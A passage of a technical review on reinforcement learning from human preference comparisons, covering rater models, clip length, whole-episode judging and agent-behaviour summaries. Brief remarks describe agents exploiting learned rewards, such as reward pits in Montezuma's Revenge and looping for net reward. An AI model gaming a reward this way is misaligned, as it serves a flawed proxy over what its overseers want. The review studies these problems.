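Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated raters who judged by regret. In each run they compared an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the highest-numbered action in each situation. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, which agent did better depended on whether going round in a loop could earn a net reward, as predicted. Including clips that run past the end of the task made the errors smaller but didn't remove them.

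The reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge may have had a similar cause, since a person judging regret could reasonably favour an agent that heads somewhere promising.

Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot on raters' choices between two replies, then have it maximise the score of its next reply as if the conversation ended there. That is hard to justify if the score is an ordinary reward, since a good reply now may cause problems three turns later. If raters judge by regret, the score already includes where the reply is likely to lead, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct, but only if the raters can foresee where it leads.

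### Goals and beliefs

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good play. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less true as raters know less about a task, and they designed the delivery game to make good play somewhat hard to recognise. Their raters had practised, though, and could see the whole map. Someone comparing two unusual chess moves by a strong program may not be able to tell which is the mistake. Marklund and Van Roy object that people build AI systems partly to get help with decisions they can't make well themselves, and that the assumption is untenable in those cases.

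In one example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking a single step left, towards the edge of a grid. Another shows it taking two steps closer to the treasure. A rater may choose the step left if they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that the robot would leave on the left and reappear on the right. A training method that uses regret and the correct map can fit this choice only by placing a large reward at the left edge. The agent then learns to head for an empty corner, although the rater wanted it to reach the treasure.

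Marklund and Van Roy therefore suggest that a choice mixes what people want with what they expect to happen next. In their formula, the rater scores each clip by

$$\text{score} = \text{partial return} + \hat{V}(\text{end})$$

where V̂ is the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come, whether or not it is correct. They call this score the bootstrapped return. The training method fits the rewards and the estimates together, then discards the estimates and trains the agent on the rewards alone. It can tell them apart because a square's reward counts whenever the agent passes through the square, while its estimated value counts only if the clip stops there. In chess, people may prefer clips in which the agent captures the queen because they expect this to lead to a win. The method should attribute this to their expectations and learn that only winning is rewarding.

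Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the shared goal from either rater's answers. But even in this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, nearly three times as many as the Atari contractors gave for a whole game.

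Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same square. Whatever the rater expects to happen from there applies to both clips and cancels out. Choosing clips this way would be simple in a small grid, but two recordings of a real robot almost never end in exactly the same situation.

The method also works if raters judge by partial return, which is the case where every estimate is 0. It fails if they judge by regret and have false beliefs about the task. The mathematical argument also assumes that each rater has a consistent idea of how events will continue, and people who spend four seconds on each pair may not. The raters in these experiments were simulated, and the human evidence doesn't clearly favour the formula. Knox and colleagues had tried a version of it on their delivery answers, using the true values in place of the raters' estimates, and it produced policies no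 better than those based on regret.

The separation covers only beliefs about what happens after the clip. If a rater is wrong about what happened during the clip because something was hidden from view, that error needs a different solution.

### Changing the raters to fit the formula

All of these proposals change the formula to suit the people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried it the other way round. They used the delivery game and tried to get people to judge either by partial return or by regret, in three ways:

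- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. Around 40 people took part in each group.
- They taught people to calculate the quantity, gave them practice pairs and corrected their answers. Each group had ten people. In a follow-up, people learned the method in the delivery game and then judged a different game with a spaceship.
- They changed only the question. One group of nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?", while a control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

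The table gives the share of answers that agreed with each formula, first in the control group, then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | Partial return, control | Partial return, influenced | Regret, control | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
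| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, more answers agreed with regret than with partial return. This supports the 2022 result, but it also left people less room to move towards regret. Displaying the number or training people in the same game clearly affected answers for both formulas. Training for regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game, apparently because the training was tiring. People in that group found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to work out the quantity than those who had learned partial return.

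Rewording the question is by far the easiest method, but its effects are hard to predict. It shifted answers towards partial return by about ten percentage points but made no clear difference for regret. In another version of the game, where tunnels send the van to random places, a question designed to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted answers towards a different one.

These experiments were small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed many of the participants, 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording and 19 of 49 in the one on training in the same game. In the training experiment, they removed 1 of 11 people from the group trained on regret but 9 of 19 from each of the other two. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, or the difference may be partly due to chance, but the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

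### Better judgement or better fit

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people turn their wishes into answers, not the wishes themselves, so that the training method interprets the answers correctly. In most of the experiments, the influenced answers led to better policies more often. In the same-game experiment, however, training people to use partial return led to worse policies than leaving them alone, even though it moved the raters closer to what the method assumes. The researchers blame the old problem of not knowing whether a move loses or gains a point.

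Closer agreement with a formula can also mean worse judgement. A rater thoroughly trained in partial return would choose the car heading for the wall more reliably than before. People seem to have sensed this. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who had learned to judge by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned regret.

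When the correct number appears on the screen, the rater hardly needs to judge, and a program could pick the better number. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present that experiment only as a proof of concept, because in practice nobody has the true rewards needed to calculate the number. Training people to use regret is more realistic, but they still have to know what the best play would have been. In the delivery game, they could work this out from the map. This training can teach raters to consider where a robot's actions are leading, but it can't give them the knowledge needed to predict the outcome.

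The strongest case for influencing raters is that it removes an ambiguity. If half the raters judge what happened and the other half judge what is about to happen, no single formula can be used to interpret all their answers correctly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately asking for both kinds of judgement. Raters could then say that winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, but that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

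### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to show the rater what happens next before asking for a judgement. With one more second of video, nobody would choose the car heading for the wall. The rater wouldn't need to estimate the value of the last frame, and the formula used by the training method would matter less.

For many tasks, evaluators would have to wait too long to see the outcome. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a purchase may not know for weeks whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method that simulates the consequences and shows them to evaluators before they give feedback. The researchers used it to train language models as consultants on three kinds of task. In simulations and in experiments with people, the resulting advice was significantly more useful than advice from models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly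 satisfied. There was also some evidence that the benefit carried over from one task to another.

The experiments covered only advice, where an evaluator can learn a lot from a single simulated outcome. The researchers expect difficulties with multi-stage processes, because a simple simulation may not capture how causes interact over a long period. They propose simulations that adapt to the situation and to what the user does next, but leave these to future work.

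Feedback in hindsight also depends on the quality of the simulation. If the simulation wrongly shows the car braking in time, the rater will approve of driving at the wall. Seeing only one outcome also encourages people to judge by results, so a foolish gamble that happens to succeed will look like a good decision. Showing several possible outcomes of the same choice would show the role of luck, but the rater would have more to watch and compare.

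## How long a clip should be

Longer clips show raters more of what follows an action, but each one takes longer to judge, so raters can judge fewer of them. Christiano and colleagues faced this trade-off in 2017 when they chose a clip length for their simulated robots.

The researchers tried the shortest possible clip, a single frame, on the robot tasks with 700 labels from a simulated rater. The agents did much worse than with longer clips, and matching the earlier results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A label on one step gives the reward model less information than a label on the 15 to 60 steps in a 1.5-second clip. Confusion can't explain the worse results, because the simulated rater's labels come directly from the true reward. People would have an added difficulty, since a still picture of a running robot doesn't show its speed.

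With human raters, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Doubling a clip's length gives the reward model more to learn from, but less than twice as much. The researchers also noticed that raters took a while just to understand the situation in a short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, and the researchers tried to choose the shortest clip length in that range. They gave no figures for these observations about human raters.

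### An hour of judging

An invented example shows why that length is sensible. Suppose people take 3 seconds to judge any pair of clips up to 1.5 seconds long, and 2 seconds per second of clip length for longer pairs.

| Clip length | Time per judgement | Judgements per hour | Total length of the clips on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 10 minutes |
| 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 30 minutes |
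| 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 300 | 30 minutes |

Half-second clips are no faster to rate than 1.5-second clips, and they show the rater a third as much behaviour. In an hour of rating six-second clips, the rater sees as much behaviour as in an hour of 1.5-second clips but gives a quarter as many answers. If each frame is less helpful in a longer clip, the hour spent on six-second clips is also less useful.

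Real judging times won't change so neatly at 1.5 seconds. If raters need a moment to orient themselves in every clip, longer clips spread that time over more footage, and the best length goes up. The best length probably also depends on the task, since it takes longer to work out what a robot is doing in a kitchen than to see which way a one-legged robot is hopping.

Christiano and colleagues also compared their 2017 experiments with work from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour and colleagues, whose raters judged whole trajectories. The 2017 experiments used about 100 times as many comparisons but less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. These figures are only a rough guide, because the earlier tasks were much simpler.

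### What a longer clip adds

A longer clip is more likely to contain something worth judging. Christiano and colleagues say that because they used clips instead of single frames, ties between two Atari clips in which the agent scored no points never made up a large majority of their simulated answers. A longer clip may also show the consequences of an action, such as the crash after a car drives towards a wall.

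For any fixed length, there are tasks in which the clips are too short to show which choice is better. Suppose an agent can leave a maze immediately with a 10-point penalty, or walk to an exit four steps away that has no penalty. If the agent loses 2 points per step, it loses 8 by walking, which is the better choice. If it loses 3 per step, it loses 12 by walking and should leave immediately. In a three-step clip, the agent can lose at most 6 points by walking in the first maze and 9 in the second, both less than 10. A rater who always prefers the smaller loss will choose walking in both mazes, so the rater's answers can't show which maze the agent is in. Four-step clips would solve this, but the same problem can then occur in a maze whose exit is five steps away.

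This is a version of a construction by Knox and colleagues, who show how to build such a task for any clip length. The construction assumes that the rater's choices contain no randomness. If raters sometimes choose the larger loss, and do so more often when the two losses are close, the frequency of those choices is some evidence of how far apart the losses are.

One advantage of short clips is that people can give more answers in the same time. A choice between left and right carries at most one bit of information, whether the clips last one second or one minute, so 1,200 answers can carry four times as much information as 300.

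Shorter clips also make it easier to tell which step led to the label. If a two-step clip should have a total reward of 4, the steps could be worth 2 and 2, or 5 and −1. A 50-step clip allows far more combinations, and the model needs other comparisons to rule them out.

Even a 1.5-second clip can mix good and bad behaviour. In one of the 2017 tasks, a robot arm had to keep its tip close to a target. Under the raters' instructions, being near for part of the clip and far for the rest counted as worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. Without such a rule, two careful raters could easily disagree about the same pair of clips.

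### Tests with a fixed number of labels

Researchers have since varied clip length in several experiments, mostly with simulated raters. A simulated rater can add up the rewards in a 50-step clip as accurately as in a one-step clip, and takes almost no time for either. Experiments with simulated raters therefore measure how much information a label carries, not how well a person judges. The results also depend on whether the researchers kept the number of labels or the amount of footage the same.

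Knox and colleagues compared clip lengths using the same number of labels for each. They generated 30 small maps for their delivery game and tried clips of 1 to 20 moves, with sets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons. One simulated rater judged clips by partial return and another by regret, which is how much worse the moves were than the best possible ones. Each rater answered both with and without random variation. The researchers then counted how often the learned rewards led to near-perfect driving.

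They then calculated a rank correlation between clip length and this success rate, where 1 means that every increase in length raised the success rate and 0 means no relationship. The table gives the average correlation over the seven sizes of comparison set.

| How the simulated rater judged | Without random variation | With random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Regret | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.47 |

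Longer clips helped most when the rater judged by partial return without any randomness. The 0.47 for regret is statistically significant, but the improvement was too small to see in the graphs. The difference makes sense because regret already accounts for what is likely to happen after the clip, while a rater judging by partial return needs a longer clip to include it. In a game without chance, the two ways of judging agree completely when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the game.

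A 20-move clip also shows 20 times as much driving as a one-move clip, which gave the longer clips an advantage, but a human rater would need more time to watch them. The experiment on real people's preferences used only three-move clips, so it can't show whether people are better at judging longer ones.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with a simulated two-legged runner. One simulated rater favoured speed and the other low energy use, and each gave 300 answers about clips of 1, 35 or 50 steps. Agents trained with the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. The agent trained with 50-step clips started more slowly, then overtook them and kept improving.

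Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each question matters more than which clips it contains, because choosing the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain brought only a modest gain. However, each rater saw 50 times as many steps in the 300 pairs of 50-step clips as in the 300 pairs of single steps (30,000 versus 600).

### Tests with a fixed amount of footage

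Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, kept the total number of steps the same, so that shorter clips meant more labels. Their method trains an agent directly from comparisons of clips, without a reward model. They assume that a rater scores a clip by the rewards in it plus a guess at what the agent will earn afterwards if it carries on in the same way. The guess can be wrong by up to an amount ν. Under these assumptions, they derive a limit on the error in estimating how good the agent's current policy is:

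$$\text{error} \leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here L is the number of steps in a clip and N is the total number of steps the rater watches before each update of the policy. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes each reward count for slightly less than the one before it. The limit holds except with a small probability δ.

The first term is the error from sampling a limited number of clips. When the total footage is fixed, longer clips mean fewer clips, so the average is less reliable. Making clips four times as long doubles this term, and watching four times as much footage halves it.

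The second term is the error from the rater's guess about the future. With one-step clips it equals ν, the full size of the possible mistake. The term shrinks as clips get longer, because the guess then concerns more distant rewards, which count for less.

For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the value of a policy lies between 0 and 10. The example also assumes 10,000 steps of footage, δ = 5% and a rater whose guess can be wrong by 5.

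| Steps per clip | Error from limited sample | Error from rater's guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.00 | 5.19 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.94 | 2.54 |
| 34 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The total is smallest at 34 steps. With four times as much footage, the minimum moves to just over 40 steps, because the footage can be cut into longer clips and still yield enough of them. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so the length that minimises it may not be the best in practice.

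Assmus and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged runner, using clips of 5 to 40 steps and six amounts of footage. As predicted, the best length rose with the amount of footage. They averaged the results over 4,000 runs, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Two of the formula's assumptions would probably fail with human raters. It assumes that watching time is proportional to the number of steps, which leaves out the time raters spend working out what is happening in very short clips. It also assumes that raters add up everything in a clip correctly, however long the clip is.

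The simulated rater in the experiment had an even greater advantage, because instead of guessing the future it used the reward the agent actually went on to earn in that attempt. It also judged every pair 50 times. In the main version of the experiment, a full training run used about 9 million steps of footage, which would take at least 60 hours to watch once at the speeds of the 2017 robot clips. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method is suitable only where feedback is easy to obtain.

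### When the training method is at fault

Some of the disadvantage of long clips comes from how the training method uses the labels. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods learn from labels on whole clips but then use the model's score for each separate step, which those labels don't determine. Their method instead uses the clip's total score to decide how strongly the agent should imitate all the actions in it.

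One experiment compared training on separate step scores with training on whole-clip scores, using ten simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. To keep the total number of steps roughly equal, it used 10,000 pairs of 64-step clips, 20,000 pairs of 32-step clips, and so on. With separate step scores, performance fell sharply as soon as clips were longer than one step, and most of the drop came by about 16 steps. Performance was much more stable with whole-clip scores.

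Single steps did well here and badly in the 2017 test, which makes sense because the two studies set their label budgets differently. Christiano and colleagues gave the agent 700 labels whatever the clip length, while Taranovic and colleagues provided more labels as clips got shorter. Taranovic and colleagues also caution that single steps give too little context for reliable judgements in practice. Their simulated rater didn't need context because it took its answers from the action probabilities of a highly trained agent.

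A second test trained the scoring model on 64-step clips and shortened only the stretches used to update the policy. The average success rate fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The labels were the same each time, so the drop came entirely from how the method used them.

Giving each clip a single score works best when the quality of behaviour is fairly even within the clip. If a robot fumbles a grasp and then recovers well, a single score makes the agent being trained imitate the fumble as strongly as the recovery. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They collected their recordings from four agents of different skill levels, so a clip from a poor agent was probably poor throughout. Ten people labelled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks, but the reported results don't compare clip lengths.

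### Simulated raters with human-like faults

Lee and colleagues designed several flawed simulated raters. The one most relevant to clip length gives more weight to the end of a clip, as a person might if they remember the last moments best. The first half of a 10-step clip carries 37% of the weight, but the first half of a 50-step clip carries only 7%.

Extending a clip backwards from 25 to 50 steps barely affects this rater's judgement. It could even do harm, because the standard reward model weights all 50 steps equally and may credit steps the rater practically ignored. The length tests described above didn't include this neglect of earlier steps, and longer clips might have done worse if they had.

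Lee and colleagues also found that, on a difficult task with a four-legged robot, agents learned better from raters who could declare ties or skip poor pairs than from a perfect rater who always had to choose. A rater who has to choose gives the same answer whether one clip is slightly better or much better.

Recent work still uses these raters. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots to suit 12 simulated users with different tastes. They used 25-step clips and either perfect raters or raters with faults from Lee and colleagues' benchmark. With the faults, their method's average satisfaction score fell from 0.51 to 0.39 in one of four settings and rose slightly in the other three. Each result comes from only three runs, so the small increases may be due to chance.

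Adding faults lets researchers check whether a training method copes with carelessness, indifference or a short memory, but the programmer has to decide how large each fault is. The rater that flips 10% of its answers does so at every clip length, whereas a person might make more mistakes on very short clips, for lack of context, and on very long ones, for lack of concentration. Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time and say that each may not exactly match real human behaviour. Combining the faults would be easy, but someone would still have to measure how people's mistakes change with clip length.

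### What is known about real raters

A search found no controlled study that varies clip length with real raters. The closest evidence is what Christiano and colleagues observed while choosing their clip length.

Other experiments give some idea of how long people take to compare clips. The 2017 contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds for a pair of one- to two-second clips. In one experiment, Adikari and colleagues judged 200 pairs of 50-step clips themselves in under 30 minutes, or less than 9 seconds per pair. In *FARPLS* (2024), people took 15.4 minutes on average to compare 36 pairs of recordings of a robot picking up and placing an object, or about 26 seconds per pair. Individual totals ranged from 6 to 22 minutes. The three experiments used different tasks and people, so they can't show how much of the extra time was due to clip length.

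Choosing a clip length requires knowing how accurate people are at each length, as well as having reliable timings. In the invented hour of judging, people might be right 60% of the time with 1.5-second clips and 90% of the time with six-second clips. If their errors were random, each quick answer would carry about 0.03 bits of information and each slow one about 0.53. The 1,200 quick answers would then carry about 35 bits in total and the 300 slow ones about 159. If accuracy were 90% at both lengths, the quick answers would carry four times as much information in total as the slow ones.

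## Whole recordings and selected moments

A short clip taken at random may miss the moment that determines whether an attempt succeeds. Researchers can instead show people the whole attempt, or only the moments most worth seeing.

### Minecraft contests judged from whole attempts

In the MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022, teams built agents to play Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks and build things in it. The contests had four tasks, and in 2022 each had a time limit:

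- find a cave (3 minutes)
- build a beautiful waterfall and take a "picture" of it from a good angle (5 minutes)
- build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it (5 minutes)
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything, then show it from all sides (12 minutes)

Minecraft has no score for how beautiful a waterfall is, so the organisers had people compare recordings of two agents attempting the same task. Both recordings began in the same world, so neither agent had the advantage of starting closer to a cave. The TrueSkill rating system turned people's choices into a ranking. It estimates each agent's skill, with a margin of uncertainty, and updates both after every comparison.

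In 2021, contractors called 80% of the comparisons a draw. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that results can be very noisy when agents behave alike. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, well ahead of the fourth at 0.05, and the organisers thought a second round of judging could plausibly reorder those three. The scores also depend on which other agents took part, so they can't be compared across years.

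For 2022 the organisers moved the judging to Amazon Mechanical Turk, as *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes. Workers needed a record of more than 10,000 accepted jobs and had to pass a quiz on Minecraft, which asked, for example, which creatures can hurt a player. For each pair of players, they answered specific questions ("Did this player create a waterfall?"), chose the better player or a draw, and justified the choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers read these justifications and removed 417 answers, about 12%, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers.

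| Task | Valid answers | Draws | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 28% | 5.0 minutes |
| Waterfall | 682 | 31% | 4.9 minutes |
| Animal pen | 914 | 44% | 5.3 minutes |
| House | 731 | 44% | 6.3 minutes |

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in their report on the contest, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, treat the drop in draws as a sign that the method works, but add that the change of raters may explain it. The agents had also changed. Most now started from a model that could already find its way around Minecraft, so there was more to tell them apart. A draw may also be the correct answer, for example when neither agent builds anything like a house.

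The average worker spent about six minutes on both recordings and the questionnaire, but a single recording would last 12 minutes if the agent used all its time to build its house. Either many recordings were shorter than that or people skipped through them. Even so, the data cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per valid answer, compared with less than a cent for each of the Atari answers of 2017.

These tasks have no true score, so nobody can say how many of the 3,049 answers were right. But the organisers included some agents whose place in the ranking was predictable. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best AI agent scored 0.73, and an agent that pressed buttons at random scored −1.35. The raters could therefore tell good play from hopeless play, but these scores don't show that they could separate two mediocre agents.

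Milani and colleagues also looked for bias in the written justifications. A program that classifies the tone of text rated 63% of them as positive even for comparisons that included the random agent. The organisers suggest that workers were being kind because they knew the players were competing. But some of the praise must have been for the random agent's opponent, and kindness towards both players wouldn't change which one wins.

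Whole recordings let raters judge several things separately. The winning agent of 2022 created waterfalls almost as often as the human experts, but Milani and colleagues found that it did much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. A record of only success or failure would not have shown this difference.

The team that came third in the 2021 contest trained a reward model on short clips labelled by simple rules, which always ranked human play above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but training on its rewards brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of its entry. The clips were apparently easy to tell apart without knowing much about the task.

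### Marking moments in a five-minute episode

Comparing whole recordings is harder when the task varies. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents in the Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms full of furniture and toys. For five minutes, a person gives the agent instructions or asks it questions, choosing what to ask next based on what the agent does. Two episodes can involve different rooms, conversations and tasks, and even episodes that begin identically soon diverge.

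In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) therefore had people judge one episode at a time. Raters went through the recording and marked moments where the agent made progress or a mistake. For example, when a person asked the agent to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, a rater gave positive marks for picking it up and putting it in the right place, and a negative mark for dropping an object on the floor. Raters made about 14 marks per episode, or 5.1 million across 364,690 episodes. Usually only one person rated each episode.

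The reward model turns these marks into comparisons between two moments in the same episode. If there is a positive mark between them, the later moment counts as better, and if there is a negative mark, the earlier one does. The training method skips pairs with both kinds of mark in between. It fits a score U to each moment with the Bradley-Terry formula, and then rewards the agent for each change in the score:

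$$\text{reward} = U(\text{next moment}) - U(\text{current moment})$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. If picking up the roll raises the score from 0 to 1 and dropping it lowers the score back to 0, an agent that does both ten times earns nothing overall. This gives some protection against reward pits like those in the Atari games, provided that the model subtracts as much for undoing progress as it added for making it.

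People who gave the agent live instructions after its training judged it successful 89% of the time, a little over nine tenths of the rate for human players. An agent trained only to imitate people did significantly worse. The raters could see what the person had asked for and follow the agent for the full five minutes, neither of which a clip of a second or two allows.

A rater who has watched a whole episode may still judge each moment on its own. Abramson and colleagues warn that people tend to make local judgements because these are easier to make, and that the method gives every mark equal weight. An agent may then avoid a step that raters often mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, if raters dislike seeing toys thrown on the floor, the agent may never learn to empty a box to get at the toy underneath. Judging longer stretches as a whole would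 help, but the agent would get far less feedback.

### How accurate the judgements were

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by the same team, also tested how well people recognise success. The researchers replayed recordings of two people interacting in the Playhouse, each up to a chosen point, such as just after an instruction, and then the agent took over. People watched the result and placed one marker at the first moment of success or failure.

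The researchers mixed in reference episodes for which they already had the correct answer, and people judged these with close to 90% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes that raters mark as successes and the share of failures that they mark as failures. Ordinary accuracy can be high even when a rater can't tell success from failure. If an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts, someone who marks everything as a success is right 90% of the time but never catches a failure. That person's balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

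A balanced accuracy of 90% could mean that people recognise 90% of successes and 90% of failures, or 98% of successes and 82% of failures. In the second case, they mistake 18% of failures for successes. This false positive rate matters most when someone has to decide whether an agent is safe to use.

Raters who make errors at this level can still rank agents correctly. If they are right 90% of the time about successes and failures alike, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 82% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 74% of the time. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. The ranking is reliable only if raters make errors at the same rates for both agents. If one agent's failures look more like successes, it can rank above a better agent.

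The ranking from this test agreed well with the ranking from live interactions, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Automatic tests with scripted instructions reached only 0.64. But the live scores also came from human judgement, so a mistake that people make in both settings would not lower the correlation.

Abramson and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them the player was at fault, often because they hadn't tried. In the other 41 the problem was the rating: 11 were plain mistakes, 15 were ambiguous, and in 15 the rater had been too strict, for instance by rejecting a row of potted plants because some were lying on their sides. The ambiguous cases included disagreements about shades of pink and about how many objects were in a room when some were out of sight. Because the review covered only supposed failures, it can't show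 how often people accepted a failure as a success.

### Choosing moments by what is at stake

Most of a long recording may be uneventful. *HIGHLIGHTS*, a method by Amir and Amir (2018), makes a short video of the moments in which the agent's choice matters most. It uses numbers that many agents already compute while learning. For each available action, the agent estimates the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual. Researchers call this estimate a Q-value. A later version of the method ranks moments by

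$$\text{importance} = Q(\text{best action}) - Q(\text{second-best action})$$

When a self-driving car approaches its motorway exit, taking the exit might be worth 10 and driving past 2, so the importance of that moment is the difference, 8. On an empty stretch of road, where one lane might be worth 10 and the other 9.9, the importance is 0.1. The method picks the moments with the highest importance and includes a few steps before and after each one.

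In the original user study, people watched highlights of three agents with different amounts of training at Pac-Man, a game of eating dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) reports that people were better at judging which agents were better when the highlights were chosen by the importance rule than when they were chosen in other ways.

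A moment's importance rating comes from the agent's own estimates, so it doesn't account for anything the agent can't detect. A car that can't detect ice will rate an icy bend as ordinary road, and the summary will probably leave the bend out.

### Choosing moments by disagreement

Highlights are less useful for comparing two good agents. Both may rate the same moments as important and do the same thing in them, so the two videos look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, propose a method called DISAGREEMENTS for this situation:

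1. One agent plays, and at every step the program checks what the other agent would do in its place.
2. When the answers differ, the program lets the other agent play on from that point for a few steps, records the result, and returns to where they split.
3. It repeats the process with the agents' roles reversed.
4. It ranks the disagreements by how much they matter and shows the top five, with both agents on the screen together.

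The program calculates how much a disagreement matters from the positions where the two agents end up. For each position, it puts both agents' ratings on a common scale from 0 to 1 and adds them together. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the two totals. If the agents rate one final position at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right but both end up in the same place, the importance is 0, however strongly the agents disagreed about the first move.

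Amitai and Amir tested both methods with 74 people and the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. The three agents had average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Each person watched summaries made by one method and chose the better agent in each of the three pairs. People who watched disagreements chose correctly more often in all three. If the method made no difference, gaps this large would appear less than 2% of the time for each pair.

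People who watched only five highlight clips per agent struggled even when one agent scored twice as much as the other. Some described the best agent as indecisive, apparently because one of its clips showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs.

The participants also rated their confidence in each choice, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, even though those who watched highlights were wrong more often. Anyone using such summaries therefore can't rely on raters to notice when they have seen too little.

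The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better moments. People in the disagreement group also saw both agents deal with the same situation on one screen, while the others watched two separate videos. Showing random moments side by side would have separated these effects.

In a second experiment, 45 people watched simulated cars on a motorway and judged which of two agents cared more about a goal, such as keeping its distance from other cars. Disagreements led to significantly more correct answers for one pair of agents, mostly because the highlights of the agent trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which the other agent had learned to prefer. Disagreements could also mislead people. In some of those clips, an agent trained to leave space in front of it drove fast in an empty lane, which may have made it look careless.

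### What a selection leaves out

A selection can be accurate about every moment it shows and still give people the wrong idea of what the agent normally does. Sequeira and Gervasio tested this with 77 people and three Frogger agents. One agent played well, and another could see cars from further away and was more cautious on the road. During training, the third had received such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never got across.

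The researchers made 11 kinds of summary, most of them four clips of about five seconds each. Some showed only situations that the agent rated highly, some only those it rated poorly, and others frequent, rare or mixed situations. People then said where each agent normally spent its time (on the river, the road or one of the strips of grass). The table shows how far their answers were from the truth, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (as different as possible).

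| Situations shown | Good player | Cautious on road | Penalised for water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Lowest-rated | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Most frequent | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Half highest-rated, half lowest-rated | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| One each of six types | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The highest-rated moments gave people a fair idea of the good player but badly misled them about the other two agents. The lowest-rated moments had almost the opposite effect for the good player and the agent penalised for water. A person who doesn't already know the agent can't tell whether the selected moments are misleading.

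Sequeira and Gervasio recommend showing a variety of moments. They conclude that showing only good or only bad moments creates false expectations, and that showing frequent and rare situations gives people a correct sense of an agent's general ability. On the question in the table, though, the mixture of frequent and rare situations worked poorly for the agent penalised for water. Summaries with one clip of each type were the safest choice, with no error above 0.22, but they contained six clips instead of four.

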